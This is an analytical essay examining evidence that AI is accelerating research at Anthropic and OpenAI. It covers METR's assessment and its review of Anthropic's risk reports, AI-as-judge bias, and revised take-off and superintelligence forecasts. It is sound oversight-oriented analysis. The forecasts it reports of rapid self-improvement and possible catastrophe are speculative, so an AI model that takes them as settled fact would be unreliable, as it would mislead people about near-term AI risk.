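The second piece of evidence was OpenAI's chart of how often agents succeed at real research tasks, sorted by how long each task would take a person. OpenAI says success rates generally rose between January and July, but Naam reads the results as flat.

Agents could be improving even if this line stayed flat, because researchers may give better agents harder tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, and one task in five is hard. Its overall success rate is 78%. Six months later it succeeds at 95% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, but researchers now trust it enough to make half of its tasks hard, so its overall rate falls to 72.5%. Sorting tasks by how long they take a person removes only part of this effect, since two six-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. OpenAI does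 say that its researchers are delegating higher-level and longer tasks.

The opposite error is also possible. If researchers learned which tasks agents are good at and stopped assigning the rest, success rates would rise even if the agents hadn't improved. To find out whether the agents are improving, OpenAI could save a few hundred real tasks and give the same ones to each new model.

Naam's broader conclusion is that automation has done much less for research than the usage figures suggest. This conclusion doesn't depend on the chart, and the number of experiments, which has grown far more slowly than the use of AI, supports it better.

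### Models as judges

AI rates AI in Anthropic's index and also in the company's figures on Claude's coding success. According to Anthropic, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. Another copy of Claude judged whether each session had clearly succeeded without corrections from the user, and it could easily miss a fault that nobody had noticed yet.

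Anthropic has checked one of its judges for bias. In the test of research decisions described in the previous section, Claude Mythos Preview beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time at moments when that choice had room for improvement. Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had already made a strong choice, and the judge rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. So the judge doesn't automatically favor what a model wrote, but it could still have a milder bias, which would matter most in close cases.

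Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. A constant bias would barely distort the trend, because it would affect February and August alike. But the trend becomes unreliable if a company changes the rating model or its instructions between measurements. A company could guard against this by having people rate a random sample of the same records each time, without telling them which month a record came from.

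The definitions are loose in other ways. Anthropic compares its eightfold rise in code with 2021–2025 in one place and with 2024 alone in another. These baselines differ because output was already climbing in 2025. OpenAI uses "researcher" to mean anyone in its research organisation, including managers and people who build its infrastructure. The companies' figures can't be compared with each other because Google counts accepted code, Anthropic counts merged lines and OpenAI counts running time.

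### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to play down

Companies that sell coding agents have an interest in showing that the agents transform how the companies themselves work. Anthropic had another reason to show this in autumn 2026, when, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, it was preparing what could be the largest initial public offering ever. Investors are likely to pay more for a company whose product is speeding up its own improvement.

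But a company also has reasons to play the effect down. If AI is greatly accelerating its research, the company may be approaching a threshold in its own safety policy, and regulators and critics will ask why it doesn't slow down. It may also want to keep its methods from competitors. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the subject of the next section, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, but accepted that leaving them out makes METR's work harder to check.

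A company is more likely to exaggerate its automation in a post about how useful its agents are, and more likely to understate it in a report arguing that its models are safe. Considering each document's purpose therefore makes more sense than discounting every figure.

### METR's review of the February risk report

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. The argument was that a model can't automate research if it can't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Claude had already reached the top of most of the tests Anthropic would have used to check whether it could do that job. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16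 of its own staff.

In May 2026, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey had only 16 respondents, and even a unanimous answer would be compatible with about one in six of their colleagues disagreeing. METR also criticised the survey's framing and coarse answer options, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to questions like these. Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

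METR's more basic objection was that the report asked whether AI could fully automate research, and so overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate research long before that. A model that can't replace a single junior researcher might still make hundreds of them much faster.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the fact that no one had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field after its release. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's report. It recommended larger surveys with finer answer options, and other kinds of evidence that would give earlier warning.

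Anthropic responded by revising the report. METR published a second version of its review alongside the first, to match the changes it expected in the public text. For the next risk report, in August, Anthropic gave METR a private version and extensive other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, this time from the models Anthropic had on 15 July. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

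## METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic

METR released this review together with a longer assessment of how fast Anthropic's research is going and how much of that speed comes from AI. METR staff worked on the assessment at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published it on 5 November. They concluded that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably comes from AI.

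### What METR could see

Anthropic gave METR its unreleased models' test scores, figures for training compute in many areas, staff numbers, and historical data on the efficiency of its algorithms. According to Zvi, who quotes METR's list at length, METR also received internal surveys of how much AI helps each team, counts of merged code, spending on AI agents, and documents about research that agents had done by themselves. METR interviewed about 15 key employees.

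The Indian Express reports that the unreleased models included three known as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026.

METR's interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a small number of cases Anthropic withheld relevant information. METR also relied on two Anthropic researchers who collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on the work. METR believes these researchers know more than anyone else at Anthropic about measuring the acceleration, but their role makes the assessment less independent. METR takes no payment for its work, although AI companies have given it access to models and tokens to run them, as KSL reports in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

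Readers see far less of the evidence than METR did. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say whether they depended on the removed evidence, as many of them did.

### Two years of progress in one

The main evidence in the public version is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic seems to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

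The 1.9 figure is the ratio of the current rate of improvement to the earlier one. If Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year, they now gain 19. This doesn't mean that the models are 1.9 times as capable, nor does it show that progress is still speeding up, since a one-time increase in the rate would give the same figure. However, METR says it may be underestimating the acceleration because some growth rates have recently increased further, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the assessment.

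METR's overall judgement is less precise than the interval for the AECI. Most of the staff who worked on the project think Anthropic improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The interval reflects how widely the scores scatter around the trend, but not the risk that the AECI is a poor measure of progress.

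METR initially thought a marked acceleration was unlikely. Research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growing compute, so some other input would have to grow remarkably fast to produce one. The acceleration METR found is therefore probably not just a result of its looking for one, though its staff still disagree about how to interpret the evidence.

### Could more compute explain it?

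METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. Compute would have to grow at a faster rate than before to speed up progress, because steady growth only maintains the existing pace.

The earlier ECI figures give a rough idea of how much training compute would have to rise. Anthropic's public models gained about 11 points a year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and a 2.7-fold increase in training compute is associated with a gain of about 6.5 points. Multiplying the yearly gain by 1.9 would add about 10 points, which corresponds to a further 4.6-fold increase in compute each year. So if Anthropic's training compute had been tripling annually, it would have had to start growing about 14-fold a year. METR had the company's figures and would almost certainly have noticed such a change.

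Critics have pointed out that Anthropic's total spending on compute grew even faster than its progress. Much of this money may have gone on serving customers, which doesn't speed up research, but some presumably paid for experiments. A company with much more experimental compute would find improvements faster even if AI did none of the research. METR's confident statement covers only training compute. METR also looked at experimental compute as a possible bottleneck, but Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the public version, so outsiders can't tell how much of the acceleration came from extra experiments.

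### How much of it is due to AI?

METR's best guess is that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, but it considers this number very uncertain. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports, with appropriate caution, that this share "could be" due to AI.

METR reached this conclusion partly by ruling out other explanations. Rodriguez explains that rapid hiring, a large amount of new data or a big research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR didn't think any of these could explain why it has lasted. METR also had direct evidence from staff, many of whom said that AI had greatly sped up their area. One described finding very promising directions only because people could try ten ideas on Claude and see which worked.

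The timing also offers limited support for the 80% figure. Progress sped up around October 2025, when Claude became good enough to write code by itself for hours at a time. But METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. METR's case for the 80% figure therefore depends mostly on what happened later in 2026, and Anthropic removed most of the reasoning from the public version.

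If AI causes 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, its own effect is smaller than 1.9-fold. For every year's worth of progress at the old pace, Anthropic now makes an extra 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. Adding only AI's part to the old pace gives 1.72, or about a 1.7-fold effect. (Dividing the acceleration up by multiplication gives almost the same answer, since 1.9 to the power 0.8 is 1.67.)

Both inputs are uncertain, so AI's effect could be quite different:

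| Pace compared with before October 2025 | If AI causes half the acceleration | If AI causes 80% | If AI causes all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.15 | 1.24 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 times | 1.45 | 1.72 | 1.9 |
| 3 times | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

If AI accounts for 80% of the increase in pace, the overall pace would have to reach 2.25 times the old one for AI's contribution alone to double it. The 80% figure describes October 2026, while the 1.9 figure is an average over the preceding year, so combining them gives only a rough estimate for either period.

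### Twelve times as productive, but twice as fast

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, double the gain staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because a gain for individuals isn't the same as a gain for the company.

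It isn't clear what people mean by "12 times as productive". When Anthropic earlier reported a fourfold gain, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* took one literal meaning to be that Anthropic would be just as happy with no AI if its technical employees did all their work four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The post called it very unlikely that AI was that useful. Employees answering a Slack poll may instead have thought of the tasks that AI does best.

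In a spring 2026 survey of technical workers, METR (2026) asked separately about gains in speed and value, which can differ a lot. Someone who uses AI to make 12 charts in the time one used to take works 12 times as fast, but the extra 11 charts may be worth very little.

Even if researchers really became 12 times as productive, progress might be only twice as fast. Suppose, as in earlier examples, that labour has a weight of one third in research effort and experimental compute has a weight of two thirds. If experimental compute stays fixed, 12 times as much effective labour raises research effort 2.3-fold (the cube root of 12). But models improve through growing training compute as well as better algorithms. If each accounted for half of the old pace, the new pace is 0.5 + 0.5 × 2.3, or about 1.6 times the old one.

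| Gain per researcher | Company's pace if labour has a third of the weight | Company's pace if labour has half the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.13 times | 1.21 times |
| 4 times | 1.29 times | 1.50 times |
| 12 times | 1.64 times | 2.23 times |

(These figures ignore the growing difficulty of research, which would lower all of them over time.)

So the 12 and the 2 are compatible, but on these assumptions low estimates of uplift are hard to reconcile with METR's result. Kwa derived an uplift of more than 2 from Anthropic's merged code. If the true figure were only slightly above 2, AI could hardly have made the whole company progress 1.7 times as fast. The uplift may be much larger, labour may have more weight than in the table, or METR may have overestimated AI's effect. AI may also help in ways that researchers' productivity doesn't capture, such as by reducing the compute that experiments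 need.

### Assistants for now

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, not by making fully autonomous contributions. METR saw some signs that autonomous work will soon play a larger role, and Rodriguez reports that these came from several parts of the training process. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder McCandlish summarised METR's view as that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

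METR therefore measured the pace of research at a company whose researchers still direct the work. The researchers' limited time constrains how much AI can speed up the work, and more autonomous agents would loosen that constraint. Nobody has yet observed a company working with such agents, so how much faster its research would go is unknown.

METR also saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. The finding is compatible with the evidence that compute already limits research at OpenAI, because a shortage of experimental compute could slow progress considerably without preventing it.

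METR concludes there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration. Rodriguez adds that METR can't rule out progress becoming much faster within six months.

### A steeper trend or one large model?

Ord has offered another reading of the AECI scores. Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Rodriguez reports that, allowing for this jump, Anthropic's progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Over a year, the difference between 1.9 and 1.4 is six months of progress at the old pace, so the jump would have to be roughly that large.

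METR's finding about compute doesn't refute Ord's argument. A company can increase its training compute at the same average rate for years and still put much of the increase into one very large run. If that run comes just after the chosen break date, the trend line after that date will look steeper even though compute isn't growing faster in the long term.

The later models are some evidence against this reading. METR explained that its estimate was higher than the 1.7-fold in the Claude Haiku system card because it added new, unreleased models. If Mythos had been a one-off jump followed by much slower progress, adding later models should have lowered the estimate. But models from still larger runs would not have lowered it, and the public version doesn't show whether the later models came from such runs.

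Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the scores were only the part of the analysis that Anthropic hadn't removed, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR does say that the hidden evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. His reply is a reasonable answer to the claim that METR relied too much on one model, but it can't persuade anyone who doesn't already trust METR's judgement.

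Future scores could show which of the two readings is right. If Anthropic makes another year of progress at 1.4 times the old pace, without another unusually large run, the average over two years would fall from 1.9 to 1.65. If the average stays near 1.9, a one-off jump can't be the explanation.

The break date raises a similar difficulty, because METR started work in August 2026 and chose October 2025 as the break after most of the scores already existed. Analysts who look for a point where a noisy series becomes steeper will usually find one, and an ordinary confidence interval that treats the date as given will be too narrow. METR tried other statistical methods, changed the benchmarks and left out some models, and Rodriguez reports that almost every version still gave about a doubling. The result therefore doesn't depend on one test or one model. But these checks mostly reuse the same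 scores, and only models that METR hadn't yet seen can provide an independent test of the date.

### One company and its rivals

Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when analysts compare its models with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its models may have been less tuned to the tests than its rivals' were.

It also accepts that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the result because the earlier rate is the denominator. For example, if Anthropic had been progressing at 80% of its normal rate, 1.9 times that rate would be only about 1.5 times the normal one.

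The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but came away convinced, according to Rodriguez. His check and METR's assessment are evidence about Anthropic, though, and other companies may not have sped up as much.

### Tasks with clear answers

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, mostly ones that a computer or a clear rubric can score. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Epoch AI gave the same caution about the 2024 acceleration. If AI improves mainly at what Anthropic can easily measure, the AECI will overstate the improvement in everything else.

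On the other side, METR argues that growth in the AECI has sometimes understated growth in what models achieve in the real world. Rodriguez's example is mathematics, where growth in test scores hasn't sped up much even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

Whichever effect is larger, the AECI isn't designed to show whether Anthropic's models are also getting better twice as fast at choosing research questions.

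### Evidence outsiders can't check

METR concedes that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. It also says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to combine them. So even readers with the full report might disagree about the conclusion.

McCandlish defends the redactions by saying that the details could help others go faster. This is a better reason for keeping the details out of a public document than for letting so few independent people see them. Zvi suggests that the US Congress subpoena the full report.

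METR has stronger terms under a separate arrangement. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can require only narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

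### What the August risk report left out

METR's companion review covers Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in the report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the speed had doubled. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the report, notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before, now that its models scored near the top of its best task-based tests.

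METR wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". According to Rodriguez, this is because the public report said that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2", while METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers.

The public statement was literally true, but readers couldn't tell from it whether the estimate was 1.97 or 1.2. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. In Anthropic's defence, the 1.97 includes every cause of the acceleration. If AI was responsible for 80% of it, AI's own effect was about 1.8-fold, so Anthropic could reasonably say that AI hadn't yet doubled its pace. Publishing the estimate with its range would have informed readers much better.

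### Anthropic's response

McCandlish wrote on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that is hard to determine. He promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it is progressing, where it stands relative to its safety policy, and what new safety and security measures it is taking.

Anthropic said on 10 November that it had met the policy's threshold, which partly answered this. Rodriguez reports that the company said it was evaluating the implications but didn't say what it would do as a result.

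## Forecasts of take-off speed and how they have changed

Within a week of METR's assessment, several forecasters moved their dates for superhuman AI research forward by a year or more. A forecast simple enough to work out by hand shows why one measurement could have such a large effect.

The forecast depends on the current pace of progress, the distance to a milestone, and how the pace changes as AI gets more capable. Suppose AI that can do all the work of AI research is four years away at the old pace. If AI doubles the pace and it stays there, the milestone is two years away. If the pace doubles and then rises by another 50% after each year's worth of progress at the old pace, the first year's worth takes 6 months, the second 4, the third 2.7 and the fourth 1.8, for a total of about 14 months.

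The same rules also produce a take-off speed, which here is the time AI then takes to make another four years' worth of progress:

| Pace of progress | Time to the milestone | Time for the next four years' worth |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at the old pace | 48 months | 48 months |
| Doubles, then falls 20% with each year's worth of progress | 35 months | 84 months |
| Doubles and stays there | 24 months | 24 months |
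| Doubles, then rises 10% with each year's worth | 21 months | 14 months |
| Doubles, then rises 50% with each year's worth | 14 months | 3 months |

In the second row, the milestone comes more than a year early even though the feedback loop is weakening, and the take-off that follows lasts longer than it would have at the old pace. Between that row and the last one, the time to the milestone differs by a factor of 2.4 and the length of the take-off by a factor of about 30. Measuring today's pace therefore helps much more in forecasting the date of the milestone than the length of the take-off, which depends mostly on how the pace changes later.

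### Two models of what follows full automation

In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, published a "compute-centric" model of take-off. He measured take-off as the time from AI that could do 20% of all cognitive work to AI that could do all of it, and his median estimate was about three years. The model covered chip research and growing spending on compute as well as software, and it included the period when AI does only part of the research.

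Two years later Davidson and Tom Houlden wrote *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* for Forethought. This paper starts at full automation, which they define as AI that replaces every human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The stock of chips stays fixed from then on. The result depends on three parameters:

- The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves as soon as AI takes over. They use a range from 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8.
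- The returns to research, r, range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- The room for improvement is how much more efficient software can become before it reaches a limit. They use 6 to 16 factors of ten, and r falls steadily to zero as software approaches the limit.

They estimate a probability of about 60% that AI makes at least three years of progress within one year, and about 20% that it makes at least ten in that time. They put the probability of three years of progress within four months at about 40%.

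These figures depend more on the initial speed-up than the argument about r might suggest. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has been responsible for half of AI progress, so with fixed chips, software must improve six times as fast as before to fit three years of overall progress into one, and 20 times as fast to fit in ten. Their distribution for the initial speed-up gives each doubling between 2 and 32 the same chance, which implies a 60% chance that it is above 6 and a 17% chance that it is above 20. The full model gives 57% and 18%, so they would have got almost the same results by assuming that the initial pace holds for a year. Feedback makes some of the simulated explosions faster and others slower, and these effects roughly cancel out over the first year.

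The evidence for the initial speed-up is thin. It includes a survey of five AI researchers, who guessed that automation on this scale would make overall progress between 2 and 20 times as fast. The geometric mean of their guesses was 5, equivalent to 10 for software alone. When the researchers were asked about each source of the speed-up separately, the equivalent figure for software rose to 28. Davidson and Houlden say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

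*AI 2027*, published a few months before Forethought's paper, used a different method. Its forecasters estimated how long people alone would need to get from one milestone to the next, then divided that time by how much AI would speed up research at each stage. For example, a gap that would take people ten years takes five months if research runs 24 times as fast. Their median time from a superhuman coder to superintelligence was about one year. Forethought's model gives roughly a 20% chance of faster progress than that.

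*ai 2027*, a wiki page of passages from the blog Astral Codex Ten, responds to people who expect a shortage of compute to slow the take-off down. It argues that about half of AI progress since 2020 has come from better algorithms, so if algorithms improved ten times as fast and compute stayed fixed, AI as a whole would improve about five times as fast. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that researchers could speed up algorithmic progress tenfold without more compute, which is the point the two sides disagree about.

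### Later, then earlier again

The group behind *AI 2027*, now called the AI Futures Project, has since revised its forecasts repeatedly, and the first big revision moved them later. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), published in December, put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Much of the change came because the group expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding.

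By April 2026, the group's forecasts were moving earlier instead of later. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's moved earlier by a similar amount. They had switched to METR's new set of tasks and added results for newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6. They had cut their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one.

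A simple extrapolation shows roughly how much these changes matter. Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of about an hour, and a working year is about 2,000 hours. A three-year horizon is therefore 12.6 doublings away, which would take 69 months at the old doubling time. A one-year horizon is 11 doublings away, which would take 44 months at Kokotajlo's new doubling time. His actual dates are earlier because his model lets horizons grow faster than exponentially. The lower requirement accounts for 6 to 9 months of the 25-month difference, and Kokotajlo lowered it because Opus 4.6 impressed him, not because of a measurement.

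Opus 4.6 also led Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, to reconsider a forecast. In January 2026, when the longest measured 50% horizon was about five hours, her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, and her 80th percentile was about 40. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.6's horizon had since been measured at about 12 hours. Her median allowed for 2.3 doublings over the whole year, and 1.3 of them had apparently happened between two models released two and a half months apart. She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally because its margin of error was huge, but she already considered her forecast much too conservative.

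In August the group changed its forecasting method, but its dates became only slightly earlier. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, listed two serious weaknesses of forecasts based on time horizons. Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagree strongly about how far the trend will bend upwards. Their preferred alternative uses coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so they subtract 1, estimate how quickly the remainder doubles, and extrapolate until it reaches the level expected of an Automated Coder. For example, an uplift of 1.5 would rise to 5 after three doublings of the remainder. They also tried extrapolating AI companies' revenue.

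### What METR's report changed

On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, the group released a much larger revision to its forecasts for a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the best human team without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that it will probably happen during 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. Lifland's median had been around 2030, as Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), so it moved about three years earlier. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

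The group names METR's report as the biggest single reason. METR's figures imply that AI alone now makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, a speed-up that the *AI 2027* scenario reaches about five months later. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. The group had moved its dates later in December 2025 largely because it expected less speed-up from partly automated research, and METR's report contradicted that expectation.

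Lifland and colleagues then produced new dates in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Keep only the runs of the group's model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extrapolate AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolate the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolate the levels of automation that Anthropic reports | Late 2027 |
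| Extrapolate the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all the methods depend on data from Anthropic, directly or through METR. The earliest date is also the least reliable. If fewer than 4% of a model's runs match what happened, the forecast comes from a few extreme runs, and the model may be wrong. The group considered various explanations for the model's failure but reached no strong conclusion about any of them.

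The dates also depend on how fast AI's contribution has been rising. When the group required its model to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 as well, the dates moved later, because most of the runs that reached 1.7 by November had been growing faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 over those months.

Small differences in the May figure change the forecast a great deal. If AI's effect went from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November, the part above 1 grew 3.5-fold in six months. At that rate, AI would be making progress 9.6 times as fast by November 2027. If the May figure was 1.4, the same calculation gives 3.1 times. The public evidence is too rough to distinguish 1.2 from 1.4.

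In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) presents a compounding extrapolation, which she calls naive, that reaches superintelligence within a year. Such extrapolations leave out bottlenecks, so they are more useful as a warning about what continued compounding would mean than as a central forecast.

Others also revised their forecasts. According to Rodriguez, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that he had been seriously wrong to expect a much smaller speed-up this year, and that the report made superintelligence within one to two years seem much more likely to him. Buck Shlegeris now gives about a one-in-three chance that AI companies build superintelligence within the next year.

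In an earlier post for Redwood Research examining Anthropic's claim of a fourfold productivity gain, Greenblatt wrote that he would radically shorten his timelines if the claim were literally true, though he thought this very unlikely. On the rough assumptions used in the previous section, a fourfold gain per researcher would make the whole company only 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast. METR's estimate of AI's effect therefore implies a gain per researcher even larger than the one he said would shorten his timelines.

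Christiano's views are striking because he spent years arguing for a gradual take-off. He now sits on OpenAI's board but, speaking for himself, said there was a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of someone overthrowing the government, as quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The article calls such short dates an outlier and says that most people who fear extreme risks from AI still think those risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

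Zvi revised his forecast only slightly. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, but not far under. Barring a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He argues that people should have revised their forecasts months earlier, because OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing much the same pace all along. He also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility.

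These revisions shouldn't all count as separate evidence. Cotra discussed her post with Greenblatt and got comments on it from Kokotajlo and Lifland. Although she works at METR, she hadn't worked on its assessment or seen the unredacted version. If METR's judgement is wrong, most of the revisions are too large for the same reason.

### Experts and their record

Two months before METR's report, Chan and colleagues from universities, policy groups and AI companies published a joint assessment. The group included the prominent AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can do months-long research projects by mid-2028, and say that people should take seriously even the possibility of full automation within a few years. They conclude that AI's help with research had probably not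 reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems were likely approaching it.

For take-off speed, Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r, which run from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI. Progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else held it back. But these estimates measure research effort by published papers. Ho and Whitfill's estimate from OpenAI's staff and compute is about 0.96, which would mean no acceleration after the initial jump. The tenfold figure therefore depends on a disputed measure of research effort, which Chan and colleagues partly acknowledge by calling the evidence preliminary and mixed.

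Experts' views also vary with where they work. The 25 researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* mostly accepted that AI could help improve itself in a repeating loop, but disagreed about when. The academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than the researchers at leading companies, who have seen more of what the newest models can do but also have more incentive to believe in them.

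Over the past 18 months, people who expected fast AI progress made the more accurate forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with results over that period. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, as did Todd himself. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. When they predicted something within six months, a forecast of six to 18 months would have done well.

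In October 2025, OpenAI announced a goal of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about 29 months later. Applying the rule to that goal gives a range from March 2028 to early 2033, though this stretches the rule much further than Todd tested it. The whole range is later than the AI Futures Project's forecast of 2027.

Still, the scores cover only one 18-month period. If progress sped up during that time for one main reason, such as reinforcement learning, nearly every forecaster will have underestimated it, and the same people could easily overestimate future progress if that cause runs out. The scores are also for forecasts of what AI could do, and no one has a record of forecasting take-off because it hasn't happened.

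### The case for slower change

Naam rejects the charts behind many forecasts of short timelines. He points out that influential forecasts predict AI will, by next year, do tasks that would take people years, whereas data from inside OpenAI and Google show it doing far shorter tasks. He also calculated earlier that the feedback loop of AI improving AI is a fifth to a tenth as strong as it needs to be to sustain itself.

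Naam is probably right that the extrapolated horizons overstate what AI can do alone in a real workplace. But this weakens the latest forecasts less than it would have a year ago, because by August the AI Futures Project had stopped treating horizons as its best method. His criticism also uses little if any data from Anthropic, which hasn't published the same kind of detail, while METR's evidence comes only from Anthropic. So both could be right about the companies they studied, at least for now. Repeating METR's assessment at OpenAI would help a great deal in deciding between them.

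Lambert accepts that models now help to build their successors, but calls the process "lossy self-improvement" because friction, such as scarce human judgement or agents repeating one another's work, reduces the gain from each round.

METR estimated the company's overall pace, so its figure of about twice as fast already includes whatever Anthropic loses to friction. But those losses could grow as a company automates more. METR's report is therefore good evidence that friction does not yet cancel most of the benefit, but much weaker evidence about how much friction there will be when agents do nearly everything. Lambert's view fits the second row of the table at the start of this section fairly well. In that row, AI speeds up research a lot, the milestone comes early, and progress then slows.

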